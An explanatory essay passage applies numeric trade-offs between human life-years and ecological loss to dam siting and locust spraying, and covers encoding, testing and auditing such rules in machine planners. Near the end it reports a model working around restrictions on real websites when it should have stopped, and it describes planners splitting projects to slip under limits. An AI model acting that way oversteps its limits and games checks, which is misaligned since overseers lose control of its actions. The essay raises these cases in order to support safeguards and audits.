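Suppose 200 people live below the proposed dam, and it puts them at risk for 30 years. If it failed, half of them would die, losing 40 years of life each. One failure would therefore cost:

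200 × 0.5 × 40 = 4,000 life-years

If the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss over the 30 years is:

4,000 × 30 × 1/10,000 = 12 life-years

The other site is a valley where the waste would remove 80% of the quality of 150 hectares for 100 years:

150 × 0.8 × 100 = 12,000 hectare-years

12,000 ÷ 53 = 226 life-years

A planner that adds up losses puts the waste above the village, and it would do so at any price for nature in Weidema's range of €350 to €3,500 per hectare-year. With a life-year still at €74,000, the valley's loss runs from 57 to about 570 life-years across that range, compared with 12 for the village.

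Now suppose the chance of failure is 1 in 500 a year:

4,000 × 30 × 1/500 = 240 life-years

The valley is now the better site by only 14 life-years, which is close enough to a tie that the method of multiplying matters a little. Multiplying by 30 slightly overstates the risk because the dam can kill the same villagers only once. The exact figure is 233.

The near-tie looks different when we consider the risk to each villager. An expected loss of 240 life-years is equivalent to six expected deaths, and each villager has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed each year, or about 3% over the 30 years. That is ten times Britain's limit for members of the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, so this dam would be unacceptable under that limit. Because half the villagers would survive a failure, a dam would meet the limit if its yearly chance of failure were 1 in 5,000 or less.

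The table shows how far each assumption would have to move, on its own, to change the weighted sum's choice.

| Input | Assumed | At 1 in 10,000, the valley wins if it is | At 1 in 500, the dam wins if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| People below the dam | 200 | More than about 3,770 | Fewer than 189 |
| Share who would die in a failure | 50% | No possible value | Below 47% |
| Years of risk from the dam | 30 | More than about 566 | Fewer than about 28 |
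| Years of damage to the valley | 100 | Fewer than about 5 | More than 106 |
| Price of a hectare-year | €1,400 | Below €74 | Above €1,480 |

The choice switches at a failure rate of about 1 in 530. At 1 in 500, almost any change to one of these inputs alters the answer, including a survey that found 12 fewer people in the village. No believable change to a single input alters it at 1 in 10,000.

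### How often waste dams fail

So the mine decision depends largely on the failure rate, at least for a planner that adds up losses. *Tailings Dam Failures and Natural Hazards in the US* (Nehiba, 2026) covers 864 US dams from 1989 to 2022. It counts nine failures, in which part of a dam collapsed or moved so that it could no longer hold back water, and 13 lesser incidents, including leaks and overtoppings. Over the 26,294 dam-years on record (a dam-year is one dam standing for one year), that is about one failure per 2,900 dam-years. Because there were only nine failures, the true rate could plausibly be between 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 6,400. It could also be higher than the records suggest, because the list of incidents is probably incomplete.

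British Columbia's record is much worse. An expert panel investigated the province's dams after one at the Mount Polley mine breached in 2014. AGU (2021), a landslide blog of the American Geophysical Union, quotes the panel's figure of 1.7 failures per 1,000 dam-years between 1969 and 2015, or about one per 590 dam-years. This rate is roughly twice the panel's benchmark for water dams in the western United States.

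Worldwide failure rates depend on a guess, because nobody knows how many tailings dams exist. SRK's *Worldwide Tailings Benchmarks Ten Years Later* assumes 3,500. With 44 major failures from 1974 to 1984 and seven from 1994 to 2004, the yearly failure rate falls from about 1 in 800 dams to 1 in 5,000. The University of Waterloo's *Historical frequency and impact of dam failures* lists 303 reported failures between 1965 and 2020, but its estimates of how many dams companies built in that period range from 6,810 to 20,230, so the share that failed is between 1.5% and 4.4%.

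The next table puts these rates into the worked case.

| Record | Yearly chance of failure | Expected loss over 30 years | Yearly risk to each villager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, 1994 to 2004 | 1 in 5,000 | 24 life-years | 1 in 10,000 |
| United States, 1989 to 2022 | 1 in 2,900 | 41 life-years | 1 in 5,800 |
| Worldwide, 1974 to 1984 | 1 in 800 | 150 life-years | 1 in 1,600 |
| British Columbia, 1969 to 2015 | 1 in 590 | 203 life-years | 1 in 1,180 |

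All four losses are below the valley's 226, so at the central rate a planner that adds up losses would build above the village on any of these records. A planner that applies the British limit as a cap would build there only on the record with the lowest rate, which exactly meets the limit. The assumed rate of 1 in 10,000 is lower than all four recorded rates, so a company that wanted to use it would need good evidence that its own dam is that safe.

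Such evidence might exist, because average failure rates hide large differences between dams. In risk assessments reported by SRK, four poorly maintained dams in Central Asia had an average yearly chance of failure of about 1 in 130, while 14 well-documented dams in the United States averaged 1 in 1,300. Newer dams may also fail less often than the long-term records suggest. According to *Rates and Causes of Tailings Dam Failures*, the failure rate has fallen since 2000 for all three of the main ways to raise a dam, except in Brazil.

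Nehiba found that dams in densely populated areas also have fewer incidents, possibly because inspectors visit them more often. An extra 100 people per square mile goes with an incident rate about 18% lower. If the same held for complete failures, the American rate would fall only from 1 in 2,900 to about 1 in 3,600.

A planner can also misread a rate. In *Modelling the Brumadinho tailings dam failure, the subsequent loss of life* (2021), Lumbroso, Davison and colleagues put a tailings dam's yearly chance of failure at about 1 in 100. Among 3,500 dams, that would mean 35 failures a year, but the world usually has between two and six. The figure may come from an older estimate that 1.2% of dams had failed over roughly a century, which is about 1 in 8,300 a year. In the worked case, using 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 8,300 would raise the dam's expected loss from 14 life-years to 1,200, and the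 planner would move the waste to the valley.

#### Brumadinho

The Brazilian dam that collapsed in January 2019 is a check on several of the assumptions. *Brazil miner Vale knew deadly dam had heightened risk of collapse* (Eisenhammer, 2019) describes internal documents from Vale, the mine's owner. In October 2018, Vale's specialists put the yearly chance of collapse at 1 in 5,000, twice the company's own maximum, and warned that a failure could kill more than a hundred people. An outside auditor had declared the dam stable in September 2018.

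With Vale's estimate of 1 in 5,000, the dam in the worked case would have an expected loss of 24 life-years, and a planner using the weighted sum would approve it. One collapse doesn't prove that the estimate was wrong. But it was lower than the average American rate, even though Vale and its predecessors had raised their dam ten times over 37 years by the method with the lowest initial cost. Vale's limit was stricter than Britain's, because it applied 1 in 10,000 to the chance of collapse and not to each person's chance of dying. At 1 in 5,000, the dam in the worked case would just pass the British test but fail Vale's.

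The assumption that half the people would die is fairly accurate. Lumbroso and colleagues estimated that 502 people were in the path of the mud, and at least 270 died, or 54%. They thought their count of the people at risk could be wrong by about 25% either way, so the true share could be from 43% to 72%. A share of 43% would reverse the near-tie at 1 in 500.

This share applies to people directly below a dam, and a planner shouldn't replace it with a worldwide average. The University of Waterloo counts 2,024 deaths in 303 failures, or about seven per failure. That average is low because many dams have few people below them. Using it would give 280 life-years per failure instead of 4,000, which would make a dam above a village look far less dangerous than it is. The basic record is also evidently unsettled, since *Tailings storage facilities, failures and disaster risk* lists fewer failures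 since 1915 (257) but more deaths (an estimated 2,650).

Warning time matters more than any of this. Nobody at Brumadinho received an official warning, according to the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Brumadinho*. In Lumbroso and colleagues' simulation of the disaster, nobody died if a warning came 15 minutes before the collapse and people reacted within a minute and knew where to go. If sirens and drills cut the share of villagers who would die from a half to a tenth, the loss from the dam that fails 1 year in 500 would fall from 240 life-years to 48. The weighted sum would then again favor putting the waste above the village, but each villager's yearly risk of death would be 1 in 5,000, still twice the British limit.

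The 30-year period is the weakest assumption. Mongabay's *Scientists now know how the Brumadinho dam disaster happened* (2024) reports that the dam collapsed three years after it went out of use. Risk may also grow as a dam ages. Nehiba estimates that 2% of American tailings dams have had an incident of some kind by the age of 25, 11% by 75 and 21% by 100, though the last figure is based on few dams.

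Counting the valley's loss for 100 years and the dam's for only 30 therefore favours the dam. Over 100 years at a constant rate, the dam's loss would be about 138 life-years on the American record and more than 600 on British Columbia's. On British Columbia's record, the valley would then be the better site. The shorter period is fair only if the company makes the dam safe when the mine closes. It can do that by draining the water, but nobody can guarantee that the company will still exist to pay for the work.

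### Locust spraying and a rare songbird

In the farming district, suppose that spraying would save 120 life-years from hunger, after allowing for the chance that the swarm flies elsewhere, and that it would poison nobody. The insecticide would remove 10% of the quality of 10,000 hectares for two years:

10,000 × 0.1 × 2 = 2,000 hectare-years

2,000 ÷ 53 = 38 life-years

Spraying is better by 82 life-years. It remains better across Weidema's range of prices for nature, which gives an ecological loss of 9 to 95 life-years.

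The spray might also have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out a songbird that lives only in this district. The GLAM survey's rate is 30 to 72 million life-years for one percent of land species. One percent is about 4,000 species, based on about 39,000 known species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians and about 350,000 of vascular plants. The rate therefore comes to 7,500 to 18,000 life-years for each species at risk for a year.

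If the planner counts the songbird's loss for one year, the expected loss is:

7,500 × 1/1,000 = 7.5 life-years

18,000 × 1/1,000 = 18 life-years

Adding the 38 life-years for the hectares brings the total to 46 to 56, so the drones should spray. But that total counts only one year of the bird's loss, and extinction is permanent. If the planner counts the loss for 100 years, the same steps give 750 to 1,800 life-years, for a total of 788 to 1,838, and the drones should not spray. Only the number of years counted has changed, and the answer flips once the planner counts more than about 5 years at the higher rate, or 11 at the lower one.

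Neither period has much support in the survey, because respondents put a value on species being at risk, not on extinction. Many species at risk survive for centuries, so a year of extinction should probably count for more than a year at risk, and the calculation may undervalue the bird. The songbird may also already be at risk, since it lives in only one district. If so, its extinction would reduce the number of species at risk, and applying the rate literally would count that as an improvement.

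Other parts of the calculation may overvalue the bird. It counts each year of absence as a new loss of the same size, although someone might think an extinction is one very bad event that doesn't become 100 times worse over a century. It also divides a judgment about thousands of species by 4,000, even though the respondents had paid little attention to amounts. Someone who cared about one percent of species might not give a single songbird exactly one four-thousandth of that concern.

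The Japanese LIME3 survey avoids the problem of duration because its questions were about permanent extinctions. At its rate of 478,300 life-years per extinction, the expected loss is 478 life-years. Adding the loss from the hectares brings the total to 516, so the drones should again stay grounded. This gives some support to the 100-year answer, although LIME3's rate came from small health losses spread across many people, not from deaths by hunger.

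The next table gives the values at which the choice changes, using 18,000 life-years per species per year.

| Input | Assumed | Counting the bird for one year, stop spraying if it is | Counting it for 100 years, spray if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years saved from hunger | 120 | Below 56 | Above 1,838 |
| Chance of losing the songbird | 1 in 1,000 | Above about 1 in 220 | Below about 1 in 22,000 |
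| Loss of quality | 10% | Above 27% | No possible value |
| Price of a hectare-year | €1,400 | Above about €3,770 | No possible value |

The decision depends on how long the planner counts the bird and on the bird's chance of extinction, and hardly at all on the number of hectares. An ecologist would have great difficulty telling a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction from a 1 in 22,000 chance.

The count of species also matters if the rare animal is a bee, because the survey didn't ask about insects. A programmer might extend the rate to cover them by raising the total number of species, which lowers the value of each one. With a million insect species added, one percent would be about 14,000 species, and the 100-year answer would still be to leave the swarm alone. At the lower GLAM rate, the answer would change to spraying if the total passed roughly 3.7 million species. Some estimates of the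 number of insect species, including undescribed ones, are higher than that.

### Both cases under each rule

The table applies the four decision rules to both cases. Under the limits, nobody's yearly risk of death may exceed 1 in 10,000, and no plan may have more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an extinction. In the mine case, no species lives only in the valley. Outranking uses the same shares of importance and thresholds as before, and counts 40 life-years as one death.

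| Rule | Dam fails 1 year in 10,000 | Dam fails 1 year in 500 | Songbird counts for one year | Songbird counts for 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Dam | Valley, narrowly | Spray | Do not spray |
| Lexical priority for human life | Valley | Valley | Spray | Spray |
| Limits, then the weighted sum | Dam | Valley | Do not spray | Do not spray |
| Outranking | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking |

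Lexical priority gives the same answer in every case because the planner compares expected deaths first and never needs to consider the hectares or the songbird. Someone who thinks that only people matter for their own sake would make the same choices here, as long as the ecological damage harmed no people. The drawback is that the company must bury the valley to avoid 0.3 expected deaths.

With the limits, the planner no longer depends on the trade-off rate at 1 in 500, where it was weakest. The limits also settle the locust case without a view on how many years an extinction lasts. But the designer then faces the difficulty of choosing the limit. If the designer allowed a 1 in 100 chance of extinction instead of 1 in 10,000, spraying would be permitted, and the choice would again depend on the number of years.

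Brazil's dam-safety law, *Lei 12334* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2010), grades a dam's potential harm by the deaths and other damage its failure would cause, however unlikely failure is. The dams that fail 1 year in 10,000 and 1 year in 500 therefore have the same potential harm. When nobody knows the probability of failure, a planner could instead set a limit on potential harm. That planner would reject both dams, and would have rejected one like Brumadinho's whatever Vale's specialists thought of its stability.

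Outranking leaves both decisions to people because the environmental losses are so large. The valley is safer than the dam, and safety carries 60% of the importance, but losing 12,000 hectare-years exceeds the veto threshold of 1,000. Spraying saves lives but loses 2,000 hectare-years, which triggers the same veto. If the designer raised the threshold to 15,000, the planner would choose the valley and spray the locusts, whether the dam failed 1 year in 500 or 1 in 10,000. The planner would still not account for the songbird unless the designer made extinction a separate measure with its own veto.

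A third option can matter more than the choice of rule. Suppose the songbird nests on 1,000 of the 10,000 hectares, and leaving them unsprayed would keep it safe but let the swarm eat a tenth of the food that spraying would have saved. The drones would then save 108 life-years from hunger, at an ecological cost of 1,800 hectare-years, or 34 life-years:

108 − 34 = 74 life-years gained

Spraying everything gains 64 to 75 life-years if the planner counts the bird's value over one year, but loses far more than it gains if the planner counts it over 100. Leaving the nesting area unsprayed is therefore the best plan, or within about a life-year of the best, for either period, and it breaks neither limit. A planner using lexical priority would still spray the nests, because leaving them unsprayed would lose 12 life-years to hunger.

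## Building the rule into a machine and checking it

A programmer can introduce mistakes when turning a sound rule into software. A designer can encode a rule in at least five ways, and mistakes are much harder to find in some than in others.

### A decision tree with reasons

A decision tree, a fixed series of questions that ends in an action, is the easiest design to inspect. *LADYBIRD* (Bendel, 2017) describes one for a robot vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds. The robot checks whether something is in its path, then whether it is an animal, then how big it is. If the animal is small enough for the nozzle to harm, as a ladybird is, the robot stops and, if necessary, alerts its owner.

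Each branch point in the tree has numbered notes giving the reasons for it, which may concern morality, cost or safe operation. A manufacturer could print the notes in the manual, and a buyer who disagreed with the reasons could choose another machine.

Errors in a tree are fairly easy to trace. If the robot stops for a slice of pizza, which can also be red with spots, its animal recognition is at fault. Bendel would combine colour sensors, pattern recognition and an image of the whole object to prevent this. If the robot sucks up a caterpillar, either the sensors missed it or the tree has no branch for caterpillars. The notes help with a less obvious error, where a branch works as written but the reason for it no longer holds. For example, a sprayer might still avoid a strip of land "because frogs breed here" years after the stream dried up.

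Bendel's decision tree sorts animals by kind and size but leaves out their numbers, which a locust-control system would have to include. Bendel also argues that a household robot needs no universal ethics, because at home only the owner's morality counts. That seems fair for a vacuum cleaner but not for a machine that manages a tailings dam, because a failure would endanger the people living below the dam, and the owner is rarely one of them.

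### Costs and limits

Much planning software gives each option a cost and picks the cheapest. A designer can encode the weighted sum by adding human and ecological loss as further terms:

cost = money + (price of a life-year × life-years lost) + (price of a hectare-year × hectare-years lost)

Mistakes here are hard to see, because a wrong number still produces a normal-looking plan. In the worked mine case with a dam that fails 1 year in 10,000, the planner used the weighted sum and chose the dam, because it lost 12 life-years and burying the valley lost 226. Suppose a data file gives the valley's area in square kilometres and the planner reads the figure as hectares. The valley's loss shrinks a hundredfold, to about 2.3 life-years, so the planner buries the valley instead.

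A tester can catch this unit error by running a case whose answer is already known. The choice should switch at a failure rate of about 1 in 530, but with the error it switches at about 1 in 53,000.

A tester should submit plans that a hard limit ought to reject. If the limit is too loose or relies on the wrong map, it never rejects anything, and without such plans it looks the same as a limit that every plan happens to meet. A limit that is too strict is easy to notice because it rejects every option.

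Some programmers replace a limit with a large penalty, which is often easier for software to handle. Suppose a drone's planner subtracts 1,000 points for spraying beside a stream. The drone will avoid the stream on ordinary days but spray beside it whenever the crop at risk is worth more than 1,000 points. The limit then fails only when the stakes are high, so testers would not see it fail during a season without a serious threat to the crop.

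### Separate objectives and learned values

A planner can also keep each kind of loss in its own units, remove any option that another beats on every count, and let a person choose from the rest. For the mine, it would remove the option of dumping the waste in the river and keep the village, valley and quarry options. If the river option were still on the list, there would be a mistake in the arithmetic.

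The order of the list can cause a subtler fault. If the cheapest site comes first and a busy manager usually approves the first entry, the company is in effect choosing on price alone. It can detect this by checking its records to see whether the manager almost never picks another site.

Finally, software can learn values from human feedback. People compare pairs of plans, and the software gives each plan a score that fits their choices. A common formula is:

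chance that people prefer plan A to plan B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The planner then searches for plans with high scores. If the reviewers judged marshes from aerial photographs, the planner may learn to favour green ones, including those choked with algae. Errors of this kind tend to appear in plans unlike any the reviewers saw. Engineers can't fix them by correcting a trade-off rate in the code, because nobody wrote one down.

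A tester has to infer the rate. One way is to take two plans that differ by one life-year and add hectare-years of damage to the safer plan until the scores are equal. If the answer is 50 hectare-years in one case and 5,000 in a very similar one, the software hasn't learned a rate that anybody could approve. (Ecoffet and Lehman's program, which learned under moral uncertainty, avoided part of this problem by keeping the weight of each moral theory adjustable.)

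### How language models weigh people and animals

A company could easily ask a large language model, the software behind chatbots, to recommend a site or draft a spraying plan. These models get some of their values from human feedback. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested how such models value animals, using psychological questionnaires designed for people, writing tasks, and a benchmark of 1,003 items about statements that discriminate by species.

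The models reliably recognised such statements but rarely condemned them. In direct trade-offs, they chose to save one human over several animals more often than human participants did. Yet they showed no preference between a human and an animal with equal mental capacities, and tended to favour an animal described as more capable than the human. The models may have been weighing mental capacity rather than species. That would be alarming in a planner, which could give less weight to a danger to a care home if a report mentioned the residents' dementia.

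*What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (Kanepajs and colleagues, 2025) tested language models with 1,850 questions based on Reddit post titles and 2,500 synthetic ones, which combined 50 kinds of animal with 50 scenarios. Other language models graded whether each answer would increase or reduce harm to animals. The results differed significantly between models and between kinds of animal, so a company that switches software suppliers may unknowingly change how its robots weigh harm to animals.

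Rewording a question can also change the answer. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice changed with the wording. The dilemmas were not specifically about nature, but a locust-control system with the same fault could answer "no" both to "Should the drones spray?" and to "Should the drones stay on the ground?"

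The answers a test permits can also affect its results. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) inferred from many forced choices that some models valued lives in certain countries far above lives in others. Much of that pattern disappeared when *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) allowed a neutral answer. A forced choice can therefore produce a trade-off rate that the model would not apply if it could decline to rank the options.

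Developers have since replaced most of the models in these tests, so the methods are now more useful than the scores. Before relying on a model, a company could describe the same mining case to it in several wordings, list the sites in both orders, give the areas in different units, and allow "neither" as an answer.

### Eureka III

Eureka III, a seabed collector from the Californian company Impossible Metals, is one of the few mining robots designed around an ecological rule. Many companies plan to vacuum nodules off the Pacific floor, but Eureka III would hover above the mud and pick them up one at a time with 16 arms, while software searched camera images for animals. The rule combines a hard limit with a quota. The robot is meant to leave any nodule with visible life on or beside it, and enough others to keep a set percentage of the nodules on the seabed.

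The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining in international waters, describes the planned trial in its *Review of the environmental impact statement* (2026). Germany's geological institute, BGR, which holds the exploration contract, submitted the statement in February 2026. The trial would last four days in the third quarter of 2027 and cover 250 by 45 metres, a little over a hectare, in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone of the Pacific. BGR would survey the site before, during and just after the trial, then again two and three years later, and compare it with an undisturbed reference site.

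Impossible Metals (2025) had planned the trial for early 2026, with two days spent picking 90% of the nodules and two days picking 50%, but its engineers were still building the collector when BGR wrote the statement. The Authority's secretariat found that the statement lacked basic information, including on the sensors, overall system control and the sediment it would stir up. The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Chair of the Legal and Technical Commission* (2026) shows that the commission had further questions in July and hoped to finish its review in 2027. In September 2026, one of the company's robots collected about 450 grams of nodules from more than 4,000 metres down, according to Marine Technology News' *Impossible Metals Tests AI Autonomous Deep Sea Mining Robot* (2026). The test showed progress in navigation and gripping, but the haul was far too small to show how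 often the software misses an animal.

#### What the cameras can detect

In the BBC's *Deep-sea mining tech advances but doubts remain*, the company's chief executive puts the system's accuracy at 95% for life of a millimetre or more. Accuracy is a poor measure of safety here, because if one nodule in 20 had a visible animal on it, software that never detected anything would also be right 95% of the time. The miss rate is the relevant measure. A system that missed 5% of the animals while passing over 100,000 occupied nodules could collect 5,000 of those nodules.

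The robot would also take some animals that its cameras can see. Impossible Metals told scientists in *Scientific Community Input on Eureka III Test in BGR Contract Area* (2024) that it would train the software not to avoid small, very common animals, such as sponges. Someone who cares about species can accept this, since the species would survive, but it would be harder for Paul Taylor to accept because he gave every organism equal worth.

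The company consulted scientists in 2022, when it was still called Impossible Mining. Its *Preliminary Scientific Consideration of Selective Harvesting Methodology* (2022) reports that they thought most of the biomass in nodule fields was inside the sediment, out of view. The scientists disagreed about how far the animals there depend on the nodules. They thought that leaving a patchwork of untouched nodules would be a vast improvement on dredging, if tests confirmed it.

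Better cameras would not address a more basic objection from Ann Vanreusel, who studies deep-sea life at Ghent University. She told the BBC that some creatures live on the nodules, so removing the nodules would harm the ecosystem even if the machine stirred up no sediment.

The Deep Sea Mining Campaign, which wants a moratorium, said in a press release that the detection system was untested and implausible at mining speed (Samoa News, *New report alleges Impossible Metals’ claims are scientifically baseless*, 2025). Impossible Metals had already tried the system in a harbour, so "untested" was too strong, but nobody has yet shown that it works at commercial speed on the deep seabed.

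The campaign also calculated from the company's own modelling that the prototype could deposit as much sediment in two days as normally settles in 125 years. That would be four tonnes over a twentieth of a square kilometre, or about 80 grams per square metre. According to Ocean Mining Intel's *Impossible Metals Collaborates with BGR to Test Hovering Selective Harvesting Robot*, the consultancy that modelled the plume stressed that it would stay within five metres of the bottom and that over 93% of the sediment would settle inside the mined area. Both claims can be true, because the campaign's is about how fast the sediment builds up and the consultancy's is about where it lands. Whether 80 grams per square metre is too much depends on the animals underneath. The International Seabed Authority is still developing thresholds for sediment, toxicity, noise and light, so there is no official limit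 to build into the robot.

The quota could also hide a camera failure. Impossible Metals said that nodules spared for their animals count towards the programmed percentage. Suppose the robot must leave 30% of the nodules and 10% have visible life. It should leave that 10% and another 20%. If the cameras failed and detected no animals, the robot would still leave 30%, so the reported percentage would be the same. But if it chose those nodules at random, it would take about 70% of the ones with visible life.

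Eureka III has no term for human loss, but Impossible Metals does compare human loss with environmental harm elsewhere. *Environmental and Social Responsibility for Deep Sea Mining* (2025) points to child labour and forced evictions around cobalt mines in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and argues that a ban on seabed mining would mean more mining on land. This is a serious argument if metal from the seabed would replace metal from those mines, but the people near them would gain nothing if it only added to the supply.

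### How a machine can follow its rule and still do harm

A machine that does exactly what its designers specified can still damage what they meant to protect, because it optimises a measure that never quite matches nature. For example, Impossible Metals found in its own simulations that profits peak when its robot takes only the largest nodules, about 6% of the total number, according to Ocean Mining Intel's *Impossible Metals Provides Insights into Its Eureka Collection System*. The company could then truthfully advertise that it leaves 94% of the nodules undisturbed.

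But that 6% holds 20% of the mass and, if all nodules have roughly the same shape, about 14% of the hard surface that animals attach to. The robot would also need to cover three and a half times as much seabed to collect the same tonnage as under an earlier plan to take 70% of the mass, and its lights, noise and sediment would reach all of that area. Leaving more nodules may still be better overall. The scientists consulted in 2022 mentioned a trend in which the gain in biodiversity levels off once nodule density reaches 5% to 20%, although some species prefer more. The percentage of nodules left behind isn't enough to determine which plan is better, so someone has to count the animals.

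A planner can also use carbon offsets to cancel real losses with promised gains. Impossible Metals plans to offset whatever carbon emissions it can't avoid. In the earlier mine example, the carbon dioxide from a longer haul caused about 2.7 expected deaths. If the mining company bought offsets for all of it, the planner would count zero deaths from those emissions, but if only half of the offsets were real, about 1.4 expected deaths would remain. A safer rule is to credit an offset only after someone has measured it.

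Other losses, such as the loss of the slow-growing nodules, have no real offset. The scientists consulted by Impossible Mining discussed leaving artificial nodules behind, but some doubted this was practical and worried that the material would change the seabed's chemistry.

A camera that can't see into mud won't detect any worms living there, and poorly written software records this as "no worms". The database needs separate entries for "looked and found none", "did not look" and "cannot detect", because only the first is evidence that a site is safe to mine.

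In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

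A mine planner could do something similar without intending to cheat. If no single project may destroy more than 1,000 hectare-years, a search for cheap plans may well split a road into five projects that destroy 900 each. Designers can reduce the risk by enforcing limits outside the planner. For example, a drone's flight controller could have its own map of forbidden areas and keep the drone out of them whatever commands the planner sends. A blocked attempt should also stop the job until a person has looked at it, because a planner that can keep trying may find a gap.

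**Dependence on the machine.** Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser use the term "ecobots" for robots that perform a function in an ecosystem. One of them, COTSbot, recognises crown-of-thorns starfish, which prey on coral, and injects them with a toxin. If a reef came to rely on such a robot, removing it could do harm, so its users might have a duty to maintain it indefinitely. Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser also warn that someone could hack ecobots, and that ecobots that learn could become too complex to control. If a mining company counts a marsh as restored but needs robots to keep it free of weeds, the planner should include the cost of running them for as long as it counts the marsh as restored.

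### Should a machine decide at all?

One argument for letting a machine weigh these harms is consistency. A manager may protect one wetland and bury a better one days later because the budget has changed. Software applies the same weights both times, and anyone can rerun the calculation. But it also repeats its mistakes, so a bad threshold in a popular sprayer harms every farm that uses it, not just the one district a bad manager would harm.

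The need for speed is a good reason to let a robot brake a truck or control a spray nozzle without human approval, but a weak reason to let it make planning choices that way. Even in the locust district, a person has time to read a recommendation if the district keeps someone on duty.

Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser separate the responsibilities of designers from those of users. It would be unfair to blame users for development they had no part in, and arguably unfair to blame designers for every later use. They think the two sets of responsibilities are closer for ecobots, because designers tailor each one to a particular place and purpose. They recommend that designers and users work together.

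A mine planner is similar, and it leaves a gap in responsibility because, after a disaster, the designer can say that the company chose the weights, and the company can say that the software chose the site. Named people should therefore sign for the weights, the limits and the final choice. The International Seabed Authority made a more modest demand of this kind when its secretariat asked BGR who had worked on the Eureka III statement and what their qualifications were.

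It is easier to hold someone to account for recorded weights than for a manager's hunch. That is a reason to have the machine calculate, but not to have it decide, since a person can use the same calculation to make the decision.

The people affected also have a claim to take part in the decision. Villagers can question a manager, produce evidence that the maps are wrong, and appeal. They may accept a decision that goes against them if somebody has listened to their reasons. A planner that treats their objections as data points doesn't give them that hearing. The marsh's animals can't object, but an authority could appoint an advocate for them, much as Christopher Stone proposed for natural objects in court. Even someone who agrees with Korecki that harming the biosphere harms humans has a reason to want an advocate, since villagers may not know which losses will eventually harm them.

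On balance, machines should make urgent or individually small choices within limits that people have set, and people should make the choices that are permanent or depend on values.

| Choice | Who should make it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Braking for a person, or closing a nozzle near water | Machine | There is no time to ask, and designers can set the response in advance |
| Which weeds to spray | Machine, while people check the season's total | Each spray matters little, but the sum may not |
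| What counts, the trade-off rate and the limits | People, in public, before the machine is in use | These are value choices |
| A site that could kill people or cause an extinction | People, after hearing those affected | Nobody can undo the loss |
| A case where the answer changes within the accepted range of rates | People | The calculation doesn't settle it |
| A case where every option breaks a limit | People | Somebody has to find another option or justify an exception |
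| Restarting after the machine has tried to break a limit | Someone with no production target to meet | A manager who is behind schedule has a reason to ignore the warning |

Human approval can become a formality. Someone who signs off on 200 recommendations a day is unlikely to read them. A company can test this by occasionally inserting a recommendation with a serious error, such as putting a dam above a school, and seeing whether anyone rejects it.

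### A checklist for an auditor

An auditor doesn't have to decide which moral view is right, but does need access to the data. The International Seabed Authority noted in 2026 that some seabed contractors had withheld data as confidential, as intellectual property or because they were waiting to publish it. With access, an auditor can do the following:

1. List the people, animals, species and places that the planner counts, and find out who chose them.
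2. Obtain each loss in its own unit, then recalculate at least one site by hand.
3. Run cases with known answers on both sides of the point where the choice should switch.
4. Submit plans that ought to break each limit, including one with enormous benefits.
5. Get the detector's miss rate for each kind of animal, under working conditions, from people who did not build it.
6. Look for blanks that the software treats as zeros.
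7. Compare the planner's forecasts with counts of people harmed and of wildlife at disturbed and undisturbed sites, before the work and for years afterwards.
8. Remove every offset that nobody has measured, and see whether the choice changes.
9. Add up the small decisions over a season, and rejoin any project that the planner has split.
10. If the software learned its values, reverse and reword the questions and compare the answers.
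11. Read the logs of blocked actions, and check how often people reject a recommendation.
12. Find the names of those who approved the weights, the limits and the site, and ask the villagers whether they had a chance to object first.
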